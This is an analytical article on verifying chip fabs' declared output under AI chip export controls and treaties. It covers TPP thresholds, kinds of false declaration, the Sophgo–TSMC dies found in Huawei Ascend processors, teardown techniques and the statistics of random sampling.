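# Hiding AI Chips in a Fab's Declared Output, and the Checks That Could Find Them

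## What a fab declares and what makes a die useful for AI

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Several draft international agreements would go further and cap how many of these chips the world makes. Such a cap depends on chip factories, or fabs, reporting their own output. Each fab would give an authority its declared product mix, a list of what it makes, for whom and in what quantity.

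An inspector would find it hard to check the list by looking at wafers, the discs of silicon on which a fab builds chips. A wafer spends months passing through the same kinds of machine whether its chips will go into phones or data centres, and it comes out covered in rows of identical rectangles. Checking is also hard because several companies handle a chip on its way to a buyer, and most of them see only part of the process.

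### From design file to finished chip

Most advanced chips begin at a design house, a firm such as Nvidia or Apple that designs chips and orders them from a foundry, a company whose fabs make chips for other firms. The dominant foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips. When it places the order, the design house knows most of what an inspector would want to know: what the chip is for, how fast it should run and, usually, who will buy it.

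The finished design is a file of geometric shapes, arranged in layers, that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Sending this file to the foundry is called the tape-out. The foundry's software checks that its machines can make the shapes (for instance, that wires are not too close together), and nobody has to understand what the circuit computes to run that check. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule aimed at foundries and packaging firms, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. BIS wrote in the rule that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

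The foundry or a specialist mask shop uses the file to make photomasks, patterned plates through which a machine prints the design onto the wafer one layer at a time. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. Whoever makes the plates sees the outline of the chip and every shape in it. But the same set can print one wafer or many thousands, so the masks show which design a fab can make but not how many wafers it prints.

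By the time the wafers have gone through the fab, the foundry knows the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 or 5 nanometres), the number of wafers, the name on the order and the size of each die (one of the rectangles that a saw will cut from a wafer). It may not know what happens to the dies next.

A packaging firm, also called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), mounts the die on a base, connects it, seals it and tests it. Some foundries do this work themselves. When an outside contractor does it, the contractor learns how many dies share the package and whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them, which the foundry might not know. HBM is memory in a vertical stack, and most leading AI accelerators depend on it. Accelerators are chips built mainly for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. After packaging, the part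 goes to a distributor, a server maker or a phone company, and from then on the foundry has only the customer's word about its use.

BIS therefore based its rule on facts that someone other than the customer can check. The foundry knows the node, and the foundry and the packaging firm can together establish the transistor count. If those facts show that a chip is advanced, BIS presumes it is an AI chip until a vetted party vouches otherwise. BIS made the fabs report to the government because few companies can make such chips, while there are many design houses and packaging firms. Before the rule, fabs struggled to notice when a customer misdescribed a chip's performance, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. One of its two writers, Fang-Wei Lin, is a former TSMC lawyer, so this account probably reflects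 how the problem looked from inside a foundry.

### What a die needs for AI work

A neural network works by multiplying tables of numbers. Computing each entry in the result means repeating one small operation many times. This operation, the multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables produces a million entries, each requiring 1,000 of these operations, for a billion in total. Almost all the entries can be computed independently, so a chip's speed grows almost in proportion to the number of multiply-accumulate units it can keep busy at once. AI accelerators therefore devote much of their area to these units.

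Keeping the multiply-add units busy is harder, because their numbers have to come from memory. Suppose a language model has 70 billion stored values at one byte each. To produce one word fragment for one user, the chip must read essentially all 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator that went on sale in 2022, reads its HBM at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the reading alone takes about a fiftieth of a second. The model would not fit in a recent phone's memory, but even if it did, the phone reads at something like 50 gigabytes a second and would need well over a second for each fragment. Adding multiply-add units to the phone chip would not shorten that time.

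The last requirement is fast links to other chips. Developers train the largest models on thousands of accelerators, which must keep exchanging partial results, so slow links delay the whole group. Phone chips don't need such links.

Despite these differences, the same factory can make all of these chips. A fab's machines deposit, print and etch whatever pattern the photomasks hold, and they can process one customer's wafers after another's. TSMC has made Apple phone processors and Nvidia's H100 on versions of the same 5-nanometre process. Graphics chips are also made on such lines, and they are harder for an inspector to tell apart from AI chips, because drawing a picture also takes a great many multiply-adds and modern graphics chips include units for AI arithmetic. An inspector can learn from a fab's equipment what it could make, but needs the design, the masks or the silicon to learn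 what it did make.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A law that treats AI chips differently from other chips has to say where one ends and the other begins. No treaty does so yet, and the most detailed attempt is in US export law, which uses two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of arithmetic speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

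MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates a second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because datasheets customarily count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. Including it keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because it handles numbers half as long. In a Bureau of Industry and Security example, 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers give a TPP of 4,800, and so do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

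Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies (processors, as opposed to memory) made on a node with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that manufacturers adopted at around 16 nanometres. Density is there to catch a chip that is small but efficient, because a buyer can make up for a low total by buying more chips. The thresholds combine the two numbers:

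| Entry in the US control list | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (upper tier) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a (upper tier) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lower tier) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lower tier) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These figures date from the January 2025 text and appear to still apply. BIS issued another rule in November 2026, but a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no changes to them.

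Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100 close to 1,980 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, assuming the chip can skip multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, without skipping, which halves the figure to about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by 16, the bit length, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The November rule includes a ceiling of 12 million TPP for certain data centres, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates with about 750 H100 chips, or a similar 16,000 each. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. Its TPP and performance density are both more than three times the upper-tier thresholds.

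The phone example is Apple's A17 Pro, the chip in the 2023 iPhone 15 Pro. Apple advertised 35 trillion operations a second for its neural engine, the part of the chip that does AI arithmetic, but did not state the bit length. At 8 bits, the usual assumption, the neural engine has a TPP of 280. The graphics unit also counts and brings the total to about 350. The die is a little over 100 mm², so its performance density is about 3.4.

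The phone's density is higher than I would expect for a consumer device, exceeding the 3.2 in the table's last row. The controls don't cover the phone because its TPP is less than a quarter of 1,600. A density threshold alone would therefore cover ordinary phone processors, and it is mainly the TPP minimum that separates them from accelerators.

TPP does not account for memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory roughly 40 percent faster, which makes it the better chip for many AI tasks. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its review of some exports to China in January 2026, it kept the definition of TPP and set a ceiling of 21,000, but it also capped memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second.

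### How many dies fit on a wafer

Die size also fixes how many chips a wafer can yield, and so how much a given number of wafers could be hiding. The standard estimate, for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, is

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. It overstates the count because whole rectangular dies cannot fill a round wafer to its edge. The second term corrects for the dies lost at the edge, whose number is approximately the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

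Leading fabs use wafers 300 mm across. For a phone-sized die of 100 mm², the formula gives 707 − 67, or about 640 dies per wafer. For a die of 665 mm² it gives 106 − 26, or about 80, and for the H100's 814 mm² it gives 87 − 23, or about 63. These are upper limits, because defects ruin some dies on every wafer. Defects ruin a larger share of big dies, which have more area for a defect to land on.

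An inspector can count the dies on a finished wafer without opening a chip, so a fab could not pass off a wafer of 63 large dies as one of 640 small ones. This check only covers size, though, so it cannot distinguish a large accelerator from a large graphics chip or a large server processor.

The formula also shows how few wafers it takes to reach a regulatory threshold. A wafer of 63 H100 dies has about a million TPP, while a wafer of A17 Pro chips has a little over 200,000. The November 2026 rule starts to require a licence for data centres serving Chinese-owned companies at 12 million TPP, which is about twelve wafers of H100s if every die works. That is less than half of one of the 25-wafer boxes fabs use to move wafers, and a large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

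### Four kinds of false declaration

A declaration can be false about the customer. The design house named on the order may have little more than a registered address, or it may be a real business, but the chips are for another buyer that the foundry could not lawfully supply. CSIS describes Chinese firms using shell companies and intermediary design firms in this way, and gives the diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei as the recent example. Those orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese design house. Everything else in such a declaration, including the die size and the node, may be accurate. Inspecting the silicon would not expose the lie unless the inspector had a chip from the hidden customer to compare it with.

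A declaration gives a false product type if it lists an accelerator as a graphics, networking or phone chip. The product type matters under US law because, below a TPP of 4,800, the controls in the table do not apply to a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 10 falls in the upper tier if its maker sells it for data centres, but outside both tiers if it is a gaming product. Images of the die help to detect a false type, because HBM interfaces and links to other chips would be unusual in a phone chip. They help less with graphics chips, because "graphics chip" and "accelerator" can both be partly true of the same chip.

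A design house may correctly declare a chip as an accelerator but understate its speed, or sell it at a lower rating than the silicon can reach. TPP is vulnerable to this because the rule defines the peak rate as the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that customers could misrepresent a chip's performance and that a foundry would struggle to check it. An inspector with a microscope can estimate how many multiply-add units a die contains, but has to run the finished chip to learn how many of them work and how fast.

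The remaining possibility is that a foundry declares a die that is only part of a larger product. Designers have a legitimate reason to split a processor into several dies, called chiplets, and join them in one package, because the machines that print the patterns expose at most about 858 mm² at a time and the H100 is close to that limit. A die with a TPP of 1,500 falls below every threshold in the table, but four of them in one package total 6,000, which is above the highest. BIS gave this as a reason for its 2025 rule. The foundry's declaration could be correct, and the packaging firm would be the first company able to see the accelerator.

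## Sophgo's orders at TSMC and Huawei's AI chips

Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, also designs AI accelerators called Ascend. The first large one was the Ascend 910 of 2019. TSMC made its compute die, the part that does the AI arithmetic, on a 7-nanometre process. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may not supply with American goods without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan use that technology, so TSMC stopped making the die in September 2020.

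When the ban came, Huawei was preparing to take over Nvidia's sales to government agencies and many state-owned companies, which China's leadership had told to drop foreign technology within three years, according to CSIS's 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei redesigned the compute die for a new accelerator, the Ascend 910B, so that SMIC, China's largest foundry, could make it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SMIC struggled to make such a large die. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 on each wafer worked fully, so Huawei had a strong motive to regain access to TSMC's fabs.

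Sophgo, the design house behind the orders, sells general-purpose processors and AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. Micree Zhan, a co-founder of the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, started it in 2019 and still held 22 percent in 2024, according to Asia Times. A company controlled by Sophgo's executives held another 33 percent. Sophgo had research offices in more than ten Chinese cities, so it was a working business rather than a shell company.

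TSMC made 7-nanometre dies for Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo that month. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were made at 7 nanometres or below and could be used for AI.

### What the evidence covers

The physical evidence that TSMC dies reached Huawei is strong. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, states that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained Ascend 910B and 910C processors and that every one contained TSMC dies. An unnamed Taiwanese official also admitted to the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

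The evidence for Sophgo's part is weaker. In April 2025, Reuters cited two people familiar with the US investigation who said the die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor (carried by BusinessWorld as *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*). Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department has published the comparison. TSMC suspended Sophgo, which fits the account, but a careful supplier might do so on suspicion alone.

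Sophgo said that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Bitmain also denied involvement and threatened to sue media outlets that claimed otherwise. If the two dies did match, Sophgo's denial is hard to believe. A compute die has to work with the memory, input-output die and software around it, so Huawei could not have bought another firm's ordinary chip and used it in an Ascend. Whoever drew up the order must have had Huawei's design or something very close to it.

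No public record shows how the dies travelled from TSMC to Huawei, or who took delivery and packaged them. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS in August 2026 that Sophgo ordered the wafers as its own products and then diverted them. He stated this as fact, but his footnotes cite only the report by Patel and colleagues.

The older ties between the companies prove little, since many Chinese technology firms probably have similar ones. Chinese media reported that a Bitmain unit worked with Huawei on a bitcoin wallet in 2018, and that Sophgo's first legal representative had worked at Huawei and left Sophgo in 2021. Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* gives a reason to doubt that Bitmain's co-founder helped Huawei. Bitmain depends on TSMC for its mining chips, so the co-founder would have risked a great deal by doing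 so.

Commerce has not publicly accused TSMC of knowing where the dies were going. TSMC says that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

### Two million dies or three

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all. A few weeks later Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million in the Reuters report. About a week after that, Patel and colleagues gave figures of 2.9 million dies and roughly $500 million of wafers. Moolenaar's letter also gives $500 million, but he took that figure from Patel and colleagues.

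The dollar figure provides a check on the other figures. TSMC does not publish its prices, but outside analysts commonly put a 7-nanometre wafer at around $10,000. At that price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. CSIS gives the die area as 665.61 mm², which means about 80 dies per wafer, or 4 million dies before any losses. The table shows the share of dies that would have to be usable for each estimate to be right.

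| Assumed wafer price | Wafers for $500 million | Dies before losses | Share needed for 2 million | Share needed for 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 55,600 | 4.4 million | 45% | 65% |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 million | 50% | 73% |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 3.3 million | 60% | 87% |

Above about $13,800 a wafer, $500 million could not have bought 2.9 million dies even if every die worked.

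To judge which share is realistic, one needs a yield for a similar die. CSIS reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies came out free of defects when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. Nvidia's die was larger, at 826 mm², so its yield has to be converted to the smaller die. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Y is the share of flawless dies, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die area in square centimetres. Nvidia's yield of 41.5 percent implies a D of about 0.107. With the same D, a die of 6.66 cm² would have a yield of 49 percent, and 50,000 wafers would give just under 2 million flawless dies.

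That is almost exactly the lower estimate. The higher one requires a yield of 73 percent, which is plausible if the count includes dies with a few faulty units switched off, as is common with large chips. TSMC had also had three more years to reduce defects by 2023. The two estimates may therefore describe the same wafers, with one counting perfect dies and the other counting usable ones. This is conjecture, since neither publication explains how its sources counted, and "more than 2 million" does not rule out 2.9 million.

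The agreement between the figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reuters reported a possible penalty of $1 billion or more and explained that the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so anyone could halve the $1 billion to get $500 million. Patel and colleagues may have had their own sources for the wafer value, but they published after Reuters.

A rough check based on Huawei's shipments gives a similar answer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, each counted as two dies. Those shipments would use about 2 million dies or slightly more, before packaging losses. SMIC made some of them, but the report expected the TSMC stock to last into 2026. If both estimates are right, Huawei must have received a very large number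 of TSMC dies, but this check is too rough to show whether it was 2 million or 3 million.

Sources also disagree about which die TSMC made. Tom's Hardware says it was the compute die of the original Ascend 910 and that TSMC had nothing to do with the 910B or 910C. That die measured 456 mm², so about 124 fit on a wafer. On the assumptions above, $500 million would have bought some 3.8 million defect-free dies, more than anyone has claimed, though a higher wafer price would remove the discrepancy. The stronger evidence against Tom's Hardware's account is that TechInsights found the TSMC die in a 910B.

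### What TSMC could see

The die was roughly 666 mm², more than six times the size of a phone processor, and TSMC could not have mistaken it for a security camera chip. But Sophgo sold AI accelerators, so an order for a large AI die was consistent with its business.

The quantity was harder to reconcile with that business. Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million of its H20 AI chips to China in 2024. An order for 2 or 3 million dies over two years would have made Sophgo, a firm with a modest public profile, one of the largest suppliers of AI chips in the country. TSMC may not have made that comparison. For TSMC, 50,000 wafers over two years is about 2,000 a month, and $500 million is about 0.3 percent of its combined sales in 2023 and 2024.

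TSMC also had the layout of the chip that Sophgo ordered, and could compare it with the Ascend 910 compute die, which it had manufactured until September 2020. The two closely resembled each other, according to Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, which relays Reuters. TSMC could have noticed the resemblance from its own records, without knowing anything about Huawei's current products or Sophgo's customers.

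Even so, TSMC might have missed the likeness. It made the old die on a version of its 7-nanometre process that prints some layers with extreme ultraviolet light. According to Heise, TechInsights traced the new die to a different version, meant for chips that run at high speed. The two versions have different rules for drawing shapes, so the designers had to redo the layout, and software that searched the two files for identical shapes would have found few. The new die was also probably almost 50% larger. An engineer could still have recognised the design from its floor plan, the arrangement of the large blocks, but a foundry's routine checks do not require anyone to look at that. It is not publicly known whether anyone at TSMC compared the two dies.

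In October 2024, a day after news of the US investigation broke, TSMC said that it had a "robust and comprehensive export system" for compliance (Taipei Times, 2024). It was more modest in its annual report the following April, arguing that a foundry's place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses its chips and for what, which makes it harder to stop third parties determined to get around the rules (Taipei Times, 2025).

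Heim's criticism applies wherever the dies went. He told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, because it was an AI design and could easily end up with a firm like Huawei. US rules already required a licence for certain advanced chips for Chinese customers. Huawei advertised the original Ascend 910 at 320 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a TPP of 5,120, which is above the upper-tier threshold of 4,800. A die of similar design would have needed a licence even if Sophgo had told the truth about everything except the die's speed.

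This criticism is harder for TSMC to answer, because it had both the design and the customer's nationality on file. TSMC's best reply is that it could not tell the chip's speed from the design and had to rely on what Sophgo declared. What Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance is not public.

The similarity also matters legally, because US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it already had. TSMC could therefore be in legal trouble even if no one had told it about Huawei's involvement.

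### The penalty inquiry and the customers TSMC dropped

On 15 January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, one of 16 additions from China and Singapore. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) accused companies such as Sophgo of acting at Beijing's behest to build up China's own advanced chip production. The press release did not mention Huawei, so the listing is not an official finding that Sophgo passed the dies to it. On the same day, BIS issued its rule presuming that advanced chips are AI chips.

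TSMC's own case appears to be still open, based on the public record. When Commerce believes a company has broken the rules, it normally sends a proposed charging letter with the dates, the value of the goods and the formula for the fine, and the company has 30 days to respond. In April 2025, Reuters found no public action against TSMC. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion, but in August 2026 Moolenaar was still calling the penalty "potential".

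The $1 billion figure assumes the legal maximum, but penalties in similar cases have varied widely. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum, $252 million, for shipping about $126 million of machinery to SMIC without licences (Novruz 2026, *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*). The disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or about 27 cents per dollar sold. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of its sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). At these ratios, the penalty for $500 million of wafers would be between about $136 million and $1 billion.

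The Applied Materials case is a poor guide to what TSMC should expect, because Applied Materials knew that its customer was SMIC. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, the company argued that assembly in South Korea had turned its machines into non-American products, and BIS rejected the argument. TSMC would argue that it did not know who the customer was.

The House Select Committee on China says TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, but Moolenaar's letter does not name them. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues gave their own assessment that Huawei was still getting networking chips and a data-centre processor from TSMC through shell companies, with the processor made on the more advanced 5-nanometre process. This conflicts with TSMC's statement that it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

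The latest cuts affect customers who have not been accused of wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that after new US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC decided to halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, which will leave most Chinese designers with the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC also reportedly held back shipments to some designers outside China while it checked their compliance, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia. TSMC had not confirmed those holds.

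## The teardowns that found TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC told the US government about the Huawei problem only after another company had found it, according to a Reuters report cited in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024). The company, TechInsights of Ottawa, takes electronic products apart and sells its findings. An authority checking a foundry's declarations could similarly buy finished products, identify who made the dies inside, and compare the results with the declarations.

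### From a product in a box to a named foundry

A laboratory has to obtain a product before it can take it apart. Chipworks, an Ottawa firm that TechInsights later absorbed, advertised on its website in 2013 that it employed two specialists to source parts. A data-centre accelerator that goes to a few large customers is much harder to get than a phone.

*The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, by the Chipworks engineers Torrance and James, describes the next steps. Engineers photograph the circuit boards, list the components and X-ray the packages to see how many dies each contains before opening it. X-rays of an iPod nano showed memory packages with four dies in each. The engineers then dissolve the packaging in acid, which leaves the die intact.

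A bare die often carries letters and part numbers. When SemiAnalysis opened Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, the marking "SEC" identified the memory dies as Samsung's (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). Such marks are quick to read, but they are part of the design, so they are weak evidence when a chip's maker has something to hide.

To see the circuit itself, technicians strip the wiring off one layer at a time and photograph each layer. According to Torrance and James, a modern laboratory needs more than a hundred recipes for this because every manufacturing process uses its own mix of materials. Software stitches thousands of images into a picture of each layer. The pictures show the floor plan, including the number of processor cores and any connections for high-bandwidth memory.

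Engineers identify the foundry mostly from a cross-section. They cut a thin slice through the chip and image it with a transmission electron microscope. They then measure the pitch of the transistors and of each layer of wires, which is the distance from one feature to the next identical one. A foundry sets the minimum pitches when it develops a process, and its customers have to design within them. Chips made for different customers on the same process therefore share many dimensions, while chips from different foundries usually don't.

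Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030, which SMIC made on its third-generation 7-nanometre process (N+3), with a cheap phone processor that TSMC made on N6, a descendant of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. They also reported how N+3 differs from SMIC's previous generation, N+2, and most of the N+2 column can be calculated from those differences.

| Distance in nanometres | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
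|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to gate (the gate is the part that switches a transistor) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard cell (the basic block of a layout) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Wire to wire, lowest layer | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Wire to wire, second layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |

No single row is enough to identify the process, because N+2 and N6 have the same spacing in the lowest wiring layer, and N+3 and N6 have the same gate spacing. The second wiring layer clearly distinguishes TSMC from SMIC, because SMIC fits three wires there for every two gates, while TSMC fits one wire per gate.

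Ahmad and Wagner took their measurements from a handful of cuts and call the finest measurements approximate. One wiring layer on the TSMC chip measured about 43 nanometres where the process should give 40, probably because the wires were sparse there. Another cut seemed to show an unfamiliar kind of logic until a chemical analysis showed that it had landed on a block of memory. These errors are small beside the 15-nanometre gap in the table's last row, so they would not lead an analyst to mistake one foundry's chip for the other's. The measurements still need care, because a beginner could easily misread a cut.

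The last step is to compare the chip with a known design. TechInsights already had a reference for Huawei's accelerators, because it had analysed the original 910 from an older Atlas card. Its summary, *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, lists the TSMC process, the memory interfaces and the blocks that do the tensor arithmetic. Cross-sections can indicate which factory made a chip, and the floor plan can indicate who designed it, but neither shows who placed the order.

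### How SMIC got the credit for the 910B

Before October 2024, most observers believed SMIC made the 910B's compute die. Huawei had lost access to TSMC four years earlier, and TechInsights had traced the Kirin 9000S, the processor in a 2023 Huawei phone, to SMIC.

Photographs of the dies seemed to support the view that SMIC made the 910B. An enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts published images of the 910 and 910B dies, which Tom's Hardware discussed in *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The 910 had 32 AI cores on 456 mm² and the 910B had 25 on 666 mm², nearly twice the area per core. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that SMIC packed transistors less tightly than TSMC, and thought it unlikely that Huawei had just made the cores much bigger.

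That inference was weak because a photograph from above shows a core's area but not how densely its transistors are packed. A core can be larger because the factory is worse or because the design is more ambitious. Only a cross-section could distinguish these explanations, and nobody had published one.

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models, and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. TechInsights reported on 9 October 2024 that the card held an Ascend 910B with a TSMC die. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public two weeks later, citing unnamed people because the TechInsights report was private. TechInsights declined to comment. Huawei replied that it had "never launched the 910B chip", although the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce reported that Baidu had ordered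 more than 1,000 of them in 2023.

At the time, heise online pointed out three possible explanations for the finding. Huawei might have stockpiled the dies before September 2020. TSMC might still have been making them, directly or through a third party. Or SMIC, which had copied TSMC's earlier 7-nanometre technology, might have copied it more exactly than anyone expected.

The stockpile was a serious possibility. In late 2023 Huawei had released a laptop with a TSMC processor made in 2020, and a microscope cannot tell a die printed in 2020 from one printed on the same process in 2023. But TSMC's order records undermined this explanation, because Sophgo's recent orders reportedly matched the die. TSMC's suspension of Sophgo also counts against a perfect SMIC copy, since TSMC had no reason to halt its own shipments over another foundry's chip. TSMC's records were therefore needed to explain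 what the teardown had found.

The older belief may also have been partly right, since some early cards may have held dies made by SMIC. CSIS's source said SMIC made these dies at a very low yield, and the Washington think tank CSET traced the 910B to servers as early as 2022, before TSMC made the Sophgo dies.

### What the 910C samples added

On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, which has two compute dies, and finished its first analyses. In October, it disclosed that multiple samples contained TSMC dies and older-generation high-bandwidth memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

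These results raised the question of whether TSMC was still supplying Huawei. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported TSMC's reply that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that it had stopped making and shipping that chip. The teardown is consistent with this, because TechInsights reported neither a new design nor a newer process, either of which would have been evidence of fresh orders. But the same photomasks could have printed the same die in 2025, so the claim that production had ended rests on TSMC's statement and records.

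The memory is even harder to trace back to a sale. Notebookcheck relayed reports that Huawei was getting some of it by removing memory from other products that were loosely packaged for that purpose. If so, a Samsung part inside a Huawei package shows that Samsung made the memory but is almost no evidence of whom Samsung sold it to.

### Buying chips at random

An authority could turn teardowns into a routine by buying chips on the market every month and checking each against the foundries' declarations. Suppose that a share f of the chips on sale carries a false declaration. One chip drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − f, and n chips are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false chip is therefore

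P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of chips are falsely declared, 100 samples give a 63 percent chance of finding one and 300 give 95 percent. (The exact number for 95 percent is 299, from ln 0.05 / ln 0.99.)

| Share falsely declared | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The formula does not include the total number of chips, so three hundred samples work as well for a hundred million chips as for one million. This makes the method attractive for a treaty, but it assumes that the laboratory recognises every false chip it opens. If the laboratory recognises only half, it needs 598 samples instead of 299.

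Which chips an inspector samples matters more than how many. Sophgo's wafers accounted for about 0.3 percent of TSMC's sales. If they had made up the same share of its dies, an inspector sampling TSMC's whole output at random would have needed about 1,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of drawing one of Sophgo's. The real number would have been higher, because dies that large make up a smaller share of TSMC's dies than of its sales. An inspector who drew one might well have passed it, since it suited Sophgo's business.

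TechInsights needed only one card because it examined the buyer's products. Huawei's accelerators usually contained TSMC dies, and every sample that Patel and colleagues counted had them. Even if SMIC had made half of the dies, five samples would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one from TSMC. An authority with a list of firms that may not receive certain chips should therefore spend most of its budget on checking those firms' products and much less on checking the general market.

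The same calculation limits what a run of identical results can prove. Patel and colleagues did not say how many processors they counted. If they counted ten, and all ten held TSMC dies, SMIC could still have produced up to about a quarter of Huawei's supply, because a random sample of ten would miss a share that size about one time in twenty.

### Where the formula misleads

A laboratory buys whatever is for sale, so its samples are not random. Diverted accelerators may go straight from the packaging firm to a closed data centre without reaching a shop or reseller. If 1 percent of declarations are false, as in the earlier example, but nine in ten of the false chips go to such a data centre, only about 0.1 percent of the chips on the market are false. The chance of finding one in 300 samples is then 26 percent instead of 95 percent. If all the false chips go there, no number of purchases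 will find any.

Samples may also not be independent. Three hundred accelerators from one reseller may all come from a single order, and would then count as little more than one draw. An authority has to spread its purchases over sellers, countries and months before it can use the formula.

Some proposals for AI treaties would sample chips at random from a declared list instead of buying them on the market. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors picking identification numbers at random from those an operator has reported for a data centre. The operator then has to show them those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected chips match the intended design. Both methods would give a more representative sample than market purchases do, but only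 of declared chips and sites. Market purchases complement them because they can turn up undeclared chips.

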